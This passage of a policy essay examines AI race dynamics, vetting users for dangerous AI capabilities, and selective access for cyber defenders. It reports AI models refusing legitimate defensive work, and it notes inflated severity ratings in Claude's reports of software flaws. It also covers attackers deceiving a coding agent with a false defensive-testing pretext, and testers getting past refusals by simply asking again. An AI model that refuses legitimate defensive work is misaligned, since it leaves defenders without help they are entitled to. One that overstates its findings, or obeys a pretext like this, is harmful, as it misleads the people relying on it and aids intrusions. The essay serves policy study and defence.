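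By September 2026 he also wanted the leading democracies to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits to the pace, and their governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He is sceptical of most cooperation with dictatorships on AI, but he had already named bioweapons as a possible exception because dictators don't want huge terrorist attacks either.

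He attached the condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, keeps that condition. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he wrote in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and he rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

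In 2024 the lead was mainly a way for democracies to get the upper hand. By 2026 it had also become the margin that would let them slow down, though it may be too small for that. If China's best models are less than a year behind, as Semafor estimated for the best open-source models, democracies that slowed down alone would lose their lead well before they had gained two years. They would first have to widen the gap through chip controls and better security, or persuade China to slow down as well.

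### A change of government

A state keeps its lead in AI when its government changes, and the next government may be worse. President Yoon had been democratically elected when he sent troops into South Korea's National Assembly. Amodei concedes that the safeguards against turning an army or intelligence service on its own people are eroding in some democracies, and that AI could help a government get around the safeguards that remain. An entente led by the United States would have to trust every future American president with its advantage.

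Elections protect the people who can vote in them. American voters can punish a president who spies on Americans, but Brazilians and Pakistanis cannot. Most of the world's population cannot remove the government of either leading power. They may still reasonably prefer the power whose own citizens can restrain it, though this protects them less than it protects Americans.

### What a race does to caution

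Before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked his colleague Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, Compton answered three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's figure, rather than fall behind.

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente in *The AGI Entente Delusion* because he thinks the winner of a race to build machines that can outthink people would probably lose control of them. In his view, the race would therefore be against American interests even if America won.

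An example with invented numbers shows how two states can end up in such a race. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Winning is worth 10 points and losing is worth -10, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If one state races, there is a 6% chance that it loses control of its AI, which hurts both states equally. If both race, the chance is 10%. The table gives each state's better choice and, in brackets, its expected points from racing and from pausing.

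| Cost to each state of a loss of control | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Race (4 against 0) | Race (−10 against −16) |
| 200 | Pause (−2 against 0) | Race (−20 against −22) |
| 300 | Pause (−8 against 0) | Pause (−30 against −28) |

When the cost is 100, both states race and each expects to lose 10 points, although neither would lose anything if both paused. At 200, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and inspections could provide that trust. At 300, each pauses whatever the other does. But if winning is worth 50 points instead of 10, and losing takes away 50, both states race in every row. Leaders who say that whoever wins AI wins are describing this last case, in which agreement is hardest.

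The New Indian Express summarises a fuller model of this kind from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its cases the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, which is what Amodei fears from China. In the model, that case ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its chip supply is cut. The newspaper's columnist therefore complains that Amodei wrote three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls might still provide more time, but they don't make Chinese officials more afraid of an accident.

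### China's answer

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive, ideologically based groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as technological monopolies and one-sided coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. The entente and the American chip controls fit these descriptions. When Amodei proposed his slowdown, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

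China is claiming an equal right to have the technology, which is different from asking for equal limits on it. The claim also suits a country that is behind in making chips. China has been content with an unequal rule when it benefited, as one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China may be sincere even if the argument serves its interests, and a government that sees controls as an attempt to hold it back has reason to smuggle chips, build its own and distrust foreign inspectors. If the lead in AI is expected to decide who rules the world, such a government may also have a reason for sabotage.

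Excluding other countries also harms the coalition itself. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that democracies have standing to make rules because other countries can help write them, and that democracies lose some of that standing when they build institutions to keep others out. It recommends a United Nations process on how to verify limits on frontier AI. IFP, an American think tank, makes a narrower proposal, that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance. Neither proposal requires the United States and China to agree on which of them should lead in AI.

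### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a government should care about the safety of foreigners. Much of the rest comes down to questions of fact:

- How much of the danger comes from people who intend harm, and how much from accident, theft and loss of control?
- Does a careful leader make careless rivals less dangerous, or does it mainly make them hurry?
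- Can one state find out what another is training? Without a way to do so, a treaty is hard to verify and a threat of sabotage is easy to misdirect.
- What is a lead worth? Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead must be in, how large it must be and how long it must last, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count.
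- Would the leader stay in control of its own system? Bauschard doubts that anyone can assume so if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant.
- How long would courts and voters keep their hold on a government that needed few people to carry out its orders?
- Would excluded states settle for a share of the benefits, or would they race, steal and sabotage?

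## Whether trustworthy holders can be identified

Any scheme that treats holders differently needs somebody to decide which to trust. Suppose a man who says he tests the computer security of hospitals asks a developer for a model that can write working exploits. The developer can check his passport, call his employer, and ask what he wants the model for and whether a hospital has agreed to the tests. It can also look for criminal convictions and banned accounts, and ask how he protects his laptop.

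These are all facts about the past or the present, but the developer wants to know about the future. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for many years when he began selling its secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 because he needed money. He passed CIA lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. The CIA's vetting is far more intrusive than anything a software company could demand of its customers.

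A developer also can't learn from vetting whether an honest user will later lend his login to a friend, sell it, or give it up under threat. The developer can reduce these risks by monitoring use and closing accounts, so it doesn't have to get every decision right at the start. But monitoring works only if misuse looks different from proper use, and in security and biology the two often look the same.

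### False names and false purposes

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. Its members told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and reports that the group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

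The operators deceived a model rather than a vetting officer, who might have caught them by asking to see a client's written consent. But most honest applicants for a hacking model would also give defensive testing as their purpose. Anthropic itself attributed the operation to China, and later accounts, including Woodward and Rogoyski's, rely largely on what the company disclosed.

Other users have lied about their employer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one who claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Anthropic believes he was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer and was drafting a weapons proposal for the Chinese navy. Users can also use somebody else's real identity. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole companies' keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.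 One attacker claimed that two companies he was extorting had also paid him genuine rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, for reporting security flaws. If that is true, he could have shown a vetting officer real evidence of legitimate security work.

The largest known use of false identities was for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It said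 Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and moved to another pool when Anthropic banned them. These are Anthropic's own counts of what its competitors did, and Fortune (2026) reported the February claims as allegations.

In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited those types of account most often. These accounts are meant for people a developer particularly wants to help, but any privilege for a deserving group gives others a reason to pretend to belong to it. A trusted-access scheme for a much more dangerous model would give them a stronger reason.

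Resale makes it even harder to know who holds a capability. Some services sell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not, and one of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. He thought he was using a Chinese model, and Anthropic had never agreed to serve him.

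All of this happened with products on general sale. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations may use. That is some evidence that strict vetting works, though a careful attempt might go undetected. A company can telephone every member of a programme with a few dozen members, even if it cannot check the identities of millions of customers.

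### Scientists with real jobs and unclear purposes

Five of the cases Anthropic published in September concern biology. The users were working scientists, or services that supplied them, and they had evaded Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. The company withheld their names and said it was not accusing them of intending harm. One grant application appeared to describe civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic concluded that in highly technical dual-use work it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". It added that openly malicious requests often come from fairly unsophisticated people.

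Scientists sometimes don't know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a perfect lie detector would have cleared them. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the programme who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned its real aim only after promotion to an inner circle.

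Anthropic's answer is to offer the most advanced biological help only to trusted users, after checking their accounts and institutions, and to keep records of what they do. This should stop many impostors and anonymous customers. It is less useful for judging what users intend, because at least one of the scientists in these cases worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional setting. An institution can, however, provide someone who is accountable for the work.

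Refusing everyone at a suspect institution would also exclude much harmless work. Anthropic examined thirty days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### People who are already inside

Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory for about twenty years. His name, employer and stated purpose were genuine, and his job required him to handle anthrax. He also helped the FBI examine material from the letters. For years investigators concentrated on a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If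 the FBI was right about Ivins, it needed nearly seven years to identify him even with a crime to investigate, and a vetting officer would have had to recognise the threat before he sent the letters.

Scientists rarely misuse their research deliberately. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with scientists from more than 30 academic institutes in Switzerland, who pointed to the anthrax letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. This is a reason to trust most laboratory staff, but it is less reassuring about the few who work on pathogens that could spread around the world, since one of them might be enough to start a pandemic.

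A developer can vet an organisation without vetting everyone who works for it. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, one of them had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for an outside company, and the group guessed where to find the new model. The Next Web reported that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They reportedly wanted to try the model and did not use it for cyberattacks.

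Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the outside company's systems. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut off the group's access. Nobody in the forum had to convince Anthropic of his good intentions, because one member already had a way to get access, so better vetting of applicants' intentions would not have helped.

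David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, he estimates that thousands of people across the forty or so approved companies probably had access to Mythos. He also says China must already have gained access, but his only evidence is that a group of hobbyists did.

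An example with invented figures illustrates his point about numbers. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 4% with 40 people and 86% with 2,000. A developer can lower this risk by approving named individuals instead of whole companies, but this makes the scheme slower and less useful to a large bank.

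### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

How much these failures matter depends partly on who is most likely to cause a disaster. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater biological danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with a lot. They model an attack as a series of steps, all of which an actor must complete to get from wanting to cause a biological event to causing one. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power, slowly at first, then steeply, before levelling off. In the model, power is distributed very unequally (as a power law), with very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

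In this model, if an attack occurs, it probably came from a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But *Who Should We Fear More* finds that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps required falls. A simpler version with invented numbers shows why. In it, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance of passing any one step, 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance, and all of them try.

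| Steps to an attack | Expected successes, strong actors | Expected successes, weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 3.5 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Six | 5.3 | 7.3 | 58% |
| Three | 7.3 | 270 | 97% |
| Ten, but better tools raise weak actors' chance to 60% a step | 3.5 | 60 | 95% |
| The same, but weak actors have only a 0.1% chance at one step | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3% |

Weak actors' disadvantage compounds over ten steps, and being more numerous doesn't make up for it. AI could change this by removing steps or making each one easier. Doubling weak actors' chance of success at every step multiplies their number of successes by about a thousand. The last row shows the effect of one step remaining very hard, which is why control over the supply of DNA could matter so much even if everyone had good advice.

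The model compares possible culprits after an attack, so it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. It also treats the steps as independent, although someone who lacks the skill for one step will often lack it for the next. No one knows how many actors of either kind want to cause a pandemic.

Vetting works best against weak actors, who may struggle to invent a convincing company or sustain a false identity for months. A government with a weapons programme can supply genuine passports, real laboratories and employees who believe the cover story. It may also be able to train its own model. As long as an attack requires many difficult steps, the most dangerous actors are the most capable ones, and screening users does little to stop them. As AI tools make attacks easier, more of the danger comes from weak actors, whom screening might stop, but those who get through are also more likely to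 succeed.

### Screening 100,000 applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a dangerous capability and 100 of them are malicious. The developer catches 95% of the malicious applicants and refuses 2% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented.

| Policy | Attackers admitted | Honest users served | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 100 | 99,900 | 0 |
| Vet each applicant | 5 | 97,902 | 1,998 |
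| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 99,900 |

Refusing everyone keeps out five more attackers than vetting does, but it also deprives 97,902 honest people of the capability. It is better than vetting only if one admitted attacker is expected to do more harm than about 19,600 honest users would gain. Vetting keeps out 95 more attackers than admitting everyone does, but it also refuses 1,998 honest people, so it is worthwhile if one attacker is expected to do more harm than about 21 honest users would gain. Between those limits, vetting is the best of the three policies if the checks cost little. The range is wide, which is a good argument for selective access even when the selection is imperfect. Vetting is hard on the people refused, though, because about 21 out of every 22 of them would be honest.

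If access were worth $10,000 a year to each honest user, refusing everyone would make sense only if the average admitted attacker did more than about $196 million of damage a year. Access to help with routine security work, such as scanning a company's own code for known kinds of flaw, is unlikely to allow that much damage. Few criminals do so much, many could use another model instead, and victims can usually restore their systems. Access to a model that finds unknown flaws in every major operating system might allow it, since a single flaw allowed WannaCry to disrupt hospitals across England.

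For pathogens, the bar may be much easier to meet. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, an admitted attacker would do more than $196 million of expected harm if access to the model gave him more than a 1 in 51,000 chance of starting one. Nobody knows the actual chance, but it would be hard to show that it was lower than this. But honest users may gain more than $10,000 each, since some of them might develop a vaccine. If the average benefit were $1 million, refusing everyone would be better only if the chance exceeded about 1 in 510.

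The example also assumes that each attacker applies only once. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a service that supplied its models to virologists in countries where Anthropic does not operate, and the service's operator was back within days. If each malicious applicant could make ten attempts under different names, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, about 40 of the 100 would get in. The bar for refusing everyone would fall from about 19,600 honest users to about 2,400. Preventing people from applying under several names may therefore do more good than interviewing them at greater length about their intentions.

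Refusing to serve anyone fully prevents the harm only if other suppliers refuse too. The same service had begun sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, so part of the harm would have remained even if Anthropic had served nobody.

### How to test the vetting

The figures of 95% and 2% are invented because no developer appears to have published real ones. A developer could measure the first by submitting false applications. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The company had no premises, but the commission issued the licence within a month without a site visit. The investigators withdrew a second application, to a state regulator, when officials there wanted to inspect the site.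 In a later test, published in 2016, one of three fictitious companies obtained a licence.

An outside body could test a trusted-access scheme in the same way, by sending false applicants with invented employers or purposes. If it sent 100 and the developer caught 95, the true detection rate for applicants of that kind would probably lie between 89% and 98%. Testers could also pose as ordinary employees of an approved company and try to share their access. They could not easily imitate a state agency that had spent years building a cover, or an honest user who later decided to misuse their access.

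The other useful figure is how often vetted users misuse the capability. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for violating its rules on cyber activity. Calculating a misuse rate also requires the number of accounts the company examined, and the count does not separate vetted users from other users.

Anthropic's September report comes closer to showing that vetting works, since it found no malicious cyber activity up to August on Mythos, whose users are vetted. But it also found none on Fable, which is open to the public. Fable's filters may have prevented misuse as effectively as vetting did on Mythos, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse of both.

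A record of no misuse among a few thousand users would still leave a lot of doubt. If none of *n* users has misused a capability, a developer can be 95% confident only that the underlying rate of misuse is below about 3/*n*. With 3,000 users, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. In the screening example, 5 of the 97,907 people admitted were malicious, or about 1 in 19,600. To be 95% confident that its own rate was no higher, a developer would need nearly 59,000 vetted users with no misuse, and it would need to be sure that it had not missed any.

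A developer that wanted outsiders to judge its scheme could publish how many people it admitted and refused, how many refusals it reversed on appeal, and how many users misused or shared their access. It would also have to say who discovered each case, because a developer that learns about misuse mainly from journalists is probably missing much of it.

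## Whether selective access helps defenders more than attackers

Even when the right people get a model first, their head start protects a hospital or a bank only if somebody finds the flaws in its software, fixes them and installs the fixes before attackers get an equally good model.

### Differential access

Policy researchers call this strategy differential access, and in 2025 some of them developed a detailed plan for it. They complained that when developers decided who could have a hacking capability, they usually considered how criminals might misuse it and seldom considered which defenders could put it to good use.

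Under their plan, developers restrict access more tightly as capabilities become riskier. A developer promotes access to a low-risk capability, for instance by publishing the model or subsidising its use. It manages access to a riskier one by checking identities and allowing some users more than others. For the riskiest, such as a system that would let a small gang mount attacks like those of a national intelligence agency, it denies access by default and admits only a few defenders. The researchers opposed shutting out every defender because everyone else would then be unprepared if a state stole the model or built its own.

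Which approach applies depends mainly on what the model can do. The developer rates the model from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A model's overall rating is its highest one, so a model that gets a 2 for one kind of hacking and a 5 for another is rated 5. Ability is much easier to measure than risk, but it is only a rough guide, because risk also depends on how much an attack costs and how well the victims can respond.

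The developer then asks how much an attack on each defender would harm society, and whether that defender could use the capability well and protect it from theft. The maker of a phone's operating system ranks high on both and might get the model with hardly any safeguards. An independent researcher might get a version that writes a demonstration exploit but won't plan an attack on a named target. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients, but it may have no staff who could check a list of 300 suspected flaws, so giving it the strongest model might only create another login for attackers to steal.

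The plan would help such a hospital indirectly, through the companies that write its software, security firms, or a government team that attacks its network on request and reports the weaknesses. Direct access would still go mostly to organisations that were already good at security. The researchers acknowledged that this could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

### Two companies' schemes

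Anthropic and OpenAI have both put versions of this idea into practice. Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with a small group of invited organisations, and had about 50 partners by late May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

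OpenAI has admitted many more organisations. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer security requests, and Daybreak combines that access with tools for finding and fixing flaws. Daybreak Blue covers ordinary defensive work with OpenAI's main models, while Daybreak Red offers fewer users specialised models for work such as penetration testing. By September, OpenAI counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). OpenAI also lets security firms use the models for clients, who get the results but no direct access (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

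Both companies also look for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and nearly everyone uses. OpenAI does this through Patch the Planet, a project it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. The counts of fixes are the most useful figures for comparing the companies, because both publish them.

| | Anthropic's open-source scans, 2 November | Patch the Planet, 25 October |
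|---|---|---|
| Projects | 680 with reported flaws | 68 |
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 | 1,995 |
| Fixes released or accepted | 629 | 466 |

### Finding flaws and fixing them

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 12% of them. The rate had improved since May, when Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, reproduced a count of 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%. But the backlog had grown. Between the two dates Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. (Some of the reports will turn out to be mistaken, which would shorten the work a little.)

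Patch the Planet's researchers try to spare maintainers work by confirming each flaw, removing duplicates and testing a fix before they send anything. According to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), they had written 679 fixes by 25 October, and maintainers had accepted 466. The accepted fixes covered 23% of the suspected flaws, a much higher proportion than Anthropic's, but averaged only about 26 a week since the project's launch in June. Anthropic had 19 times as many suspected flaws and got slightly fewer fixes a week. Finding more flaws would therefore do little for open-source software until more people can repair them.

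One reason is that few people do the repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Fixes can also introduce new faults. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that maintainers had already accepted and found 21 new faults, none of which weakened security.

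Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Security product to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft has issued more than 5,100 security fixes this year, including nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase, but not any particular access scheme. OpenAI reports that by June, people had marked more than 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and software had judged another 500,000 fixed. OpenAI sells the tool, and its totals probably include many minor problems.

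Counts of fixes can be hard to interpret. In November OpenAI previewed its GPT-6 Cyber model and described the model's work on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two accounts. According to CyberScoop, the model wrote exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, and their owners patched all of them. TechCrunch described patches prepared for 948 "potential issues", at a cost of $1.2 million. If CyberScoop is right, this one project led to more fixes than all of Anthropic's open-source scans, at about $1,300 per fix. On TechCrunch's account, outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws were real or how many patches the maintainers accepted.

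### What the critics of Glasswing found

Schneier objected in the spring, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has since checked Anthropic's public ledger several times. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. It also reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws, and had nine still to assess.

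Claude's severity ratings also look inflated. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. This is a good reason to discount Anthropic's early totals of serious flaws, many of which used Claude's ratings.

Some of Garrity's other evidence is weaker. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase does not support Garrity's inference that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic held them back.

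He also points out that attackers have exploited only 2 (0.45%) of the 442 catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic. Attackers ignore most flaws, so this low rate doesn't prove that the danger was exaggerated. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public catalogue this year, only about 200 (0.2%) are on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. VulnCheck uses its own list, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the flaws credited to Anthropic look about as attractive to attackers as any others. The low rate also means that a selective access scheme could fix thousands of flaws and prevent very few break-ins.

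### How long the head start lasts

A vetted defender's advantage shrinks once an equally capable open-weight model is released. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The 4-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. The 7-month estimate comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

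If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that inference because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was an early sign of how fast open models were catching up. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested it on a simulated attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

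The evaluators also gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and asked it to write exploits. The worst outcome for a victim is that the attacker can run any code he likes. The best models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

Three months after Mythos Preview, the best open model was still well behind, though ten attempts are too few to measure the gap precisely. A model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. Many hospitals and town halls have networks like that. Moonshot has since published the weights,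 as TechInformed reports.

The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap between 17 and 28.5 steps is roughly that between an attacker with Kimi K3 and a vetted defender with one of the least restricted American models. An unvetted defender has the public version, which refuses much of this work, so they may be no better equipped than the attacker, or even worse off.

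### What defenders can do in a few months

Four months is usually long enough to fix a single flaw. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and by convention the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. Together that is about two months. But the average can only include patched bugs, and most of the bugs Anthropic has reported are still unpatched.

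Partial repair may also help less than it seems. Suppose a network contains ten flaws that a model could find. If defenders have an independent 90% chance of fixing each one in time, they have only a 35% chance of fixing all ten. If their chance of fixing each one is 99%, their chance of fixing all ten is 90%. An attacker often needs several flaws in succession, so fixing some of them still slows the attack, but a determined attacker whose model can keep working has little reason to stop at the first obstacle.

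A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one criminal or hostile operation that turns new patches into working attacks without human involvement. Organisations that update within a day benefit from the patch, but those that take three months may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. Finding it is still worthwhile if attackers would soon have found it anyway, and some evidence suggests they would. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely, say they have seen several cases of another researcher independently finding a security bug that AI tools had already identified. Garrity also found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

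The most skilled attackers don't need to wait for an open model, so selective access gives defenders a chance to catch up with them rather than a head start. For example, a group that Google suspects of working for China exploited an unknown flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a fix appeared.

### Defenders whom a model refuses

Suppose an intruder has left a program on a hospital's server, and a technician asks an AI model what it does and whether the same method would work on the other servers. These questions may look like a request for help with an attack. If the model refuses to answer, the technician loses time while the intruder continues the attack using a model that doesn't refuse.

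There is good evidence that refusals hinder attackers very little. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint assessment. Running these models is also cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $85 with the older Claude models it used for comparison.

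There is much less evidence about the harm to defenders. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. These complaints aren't backed by a count of cases, and they come from people who want more access. But what the companies have done supports the complaints to some extent, because it would have been unnecessary if the ordinary models had served defenders well. OpenAI designed the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals in specialised work, and Anthropic set up a verification programme so that security professionals could work without some of its safeguards.

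A defender who is refused access can also run an open model, and a hospital might prefer to, since its data would stay on its own machines. This limits the harm of refusal, because the defender can at least match the attacker's tools. But running an open model requires hardware and someone with the skills to do it, and the organisations that most often lack both are also the least likely to pass vetting.

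### Organisations left out

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of which serve a few thousand people at most. Even if every organisation in Daybreak were a water company, the programme would cover 4% of these systems. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support over six months, mainly for utilities, local governments, small banks, charities and open-source projects. It also began a pilot with a body that shares security information among thousands of American public organisations, including hospitals and schools.

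According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company hasn't said how many defenders are in the pilot's first group. A small utility can use credit to pay for a scan, but not to get an engineer who understands its twenty-year-old control system and is willing to change it. OpenAI offers training for this reason, and it says that after attacks on American water systems, several teams used its help to develop and confirm fixes while the water kept running. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), OpenAI added tools in November that investigate a flaw and prepare a patch for an engineer to review, so a utility would still need that engineer.

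Poor countries are further from access. By June OpenAI had agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds Poland, Ukraine and NATO. Neither announcement names a government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. (Governments also influence who gets access, which is a separate problem.)

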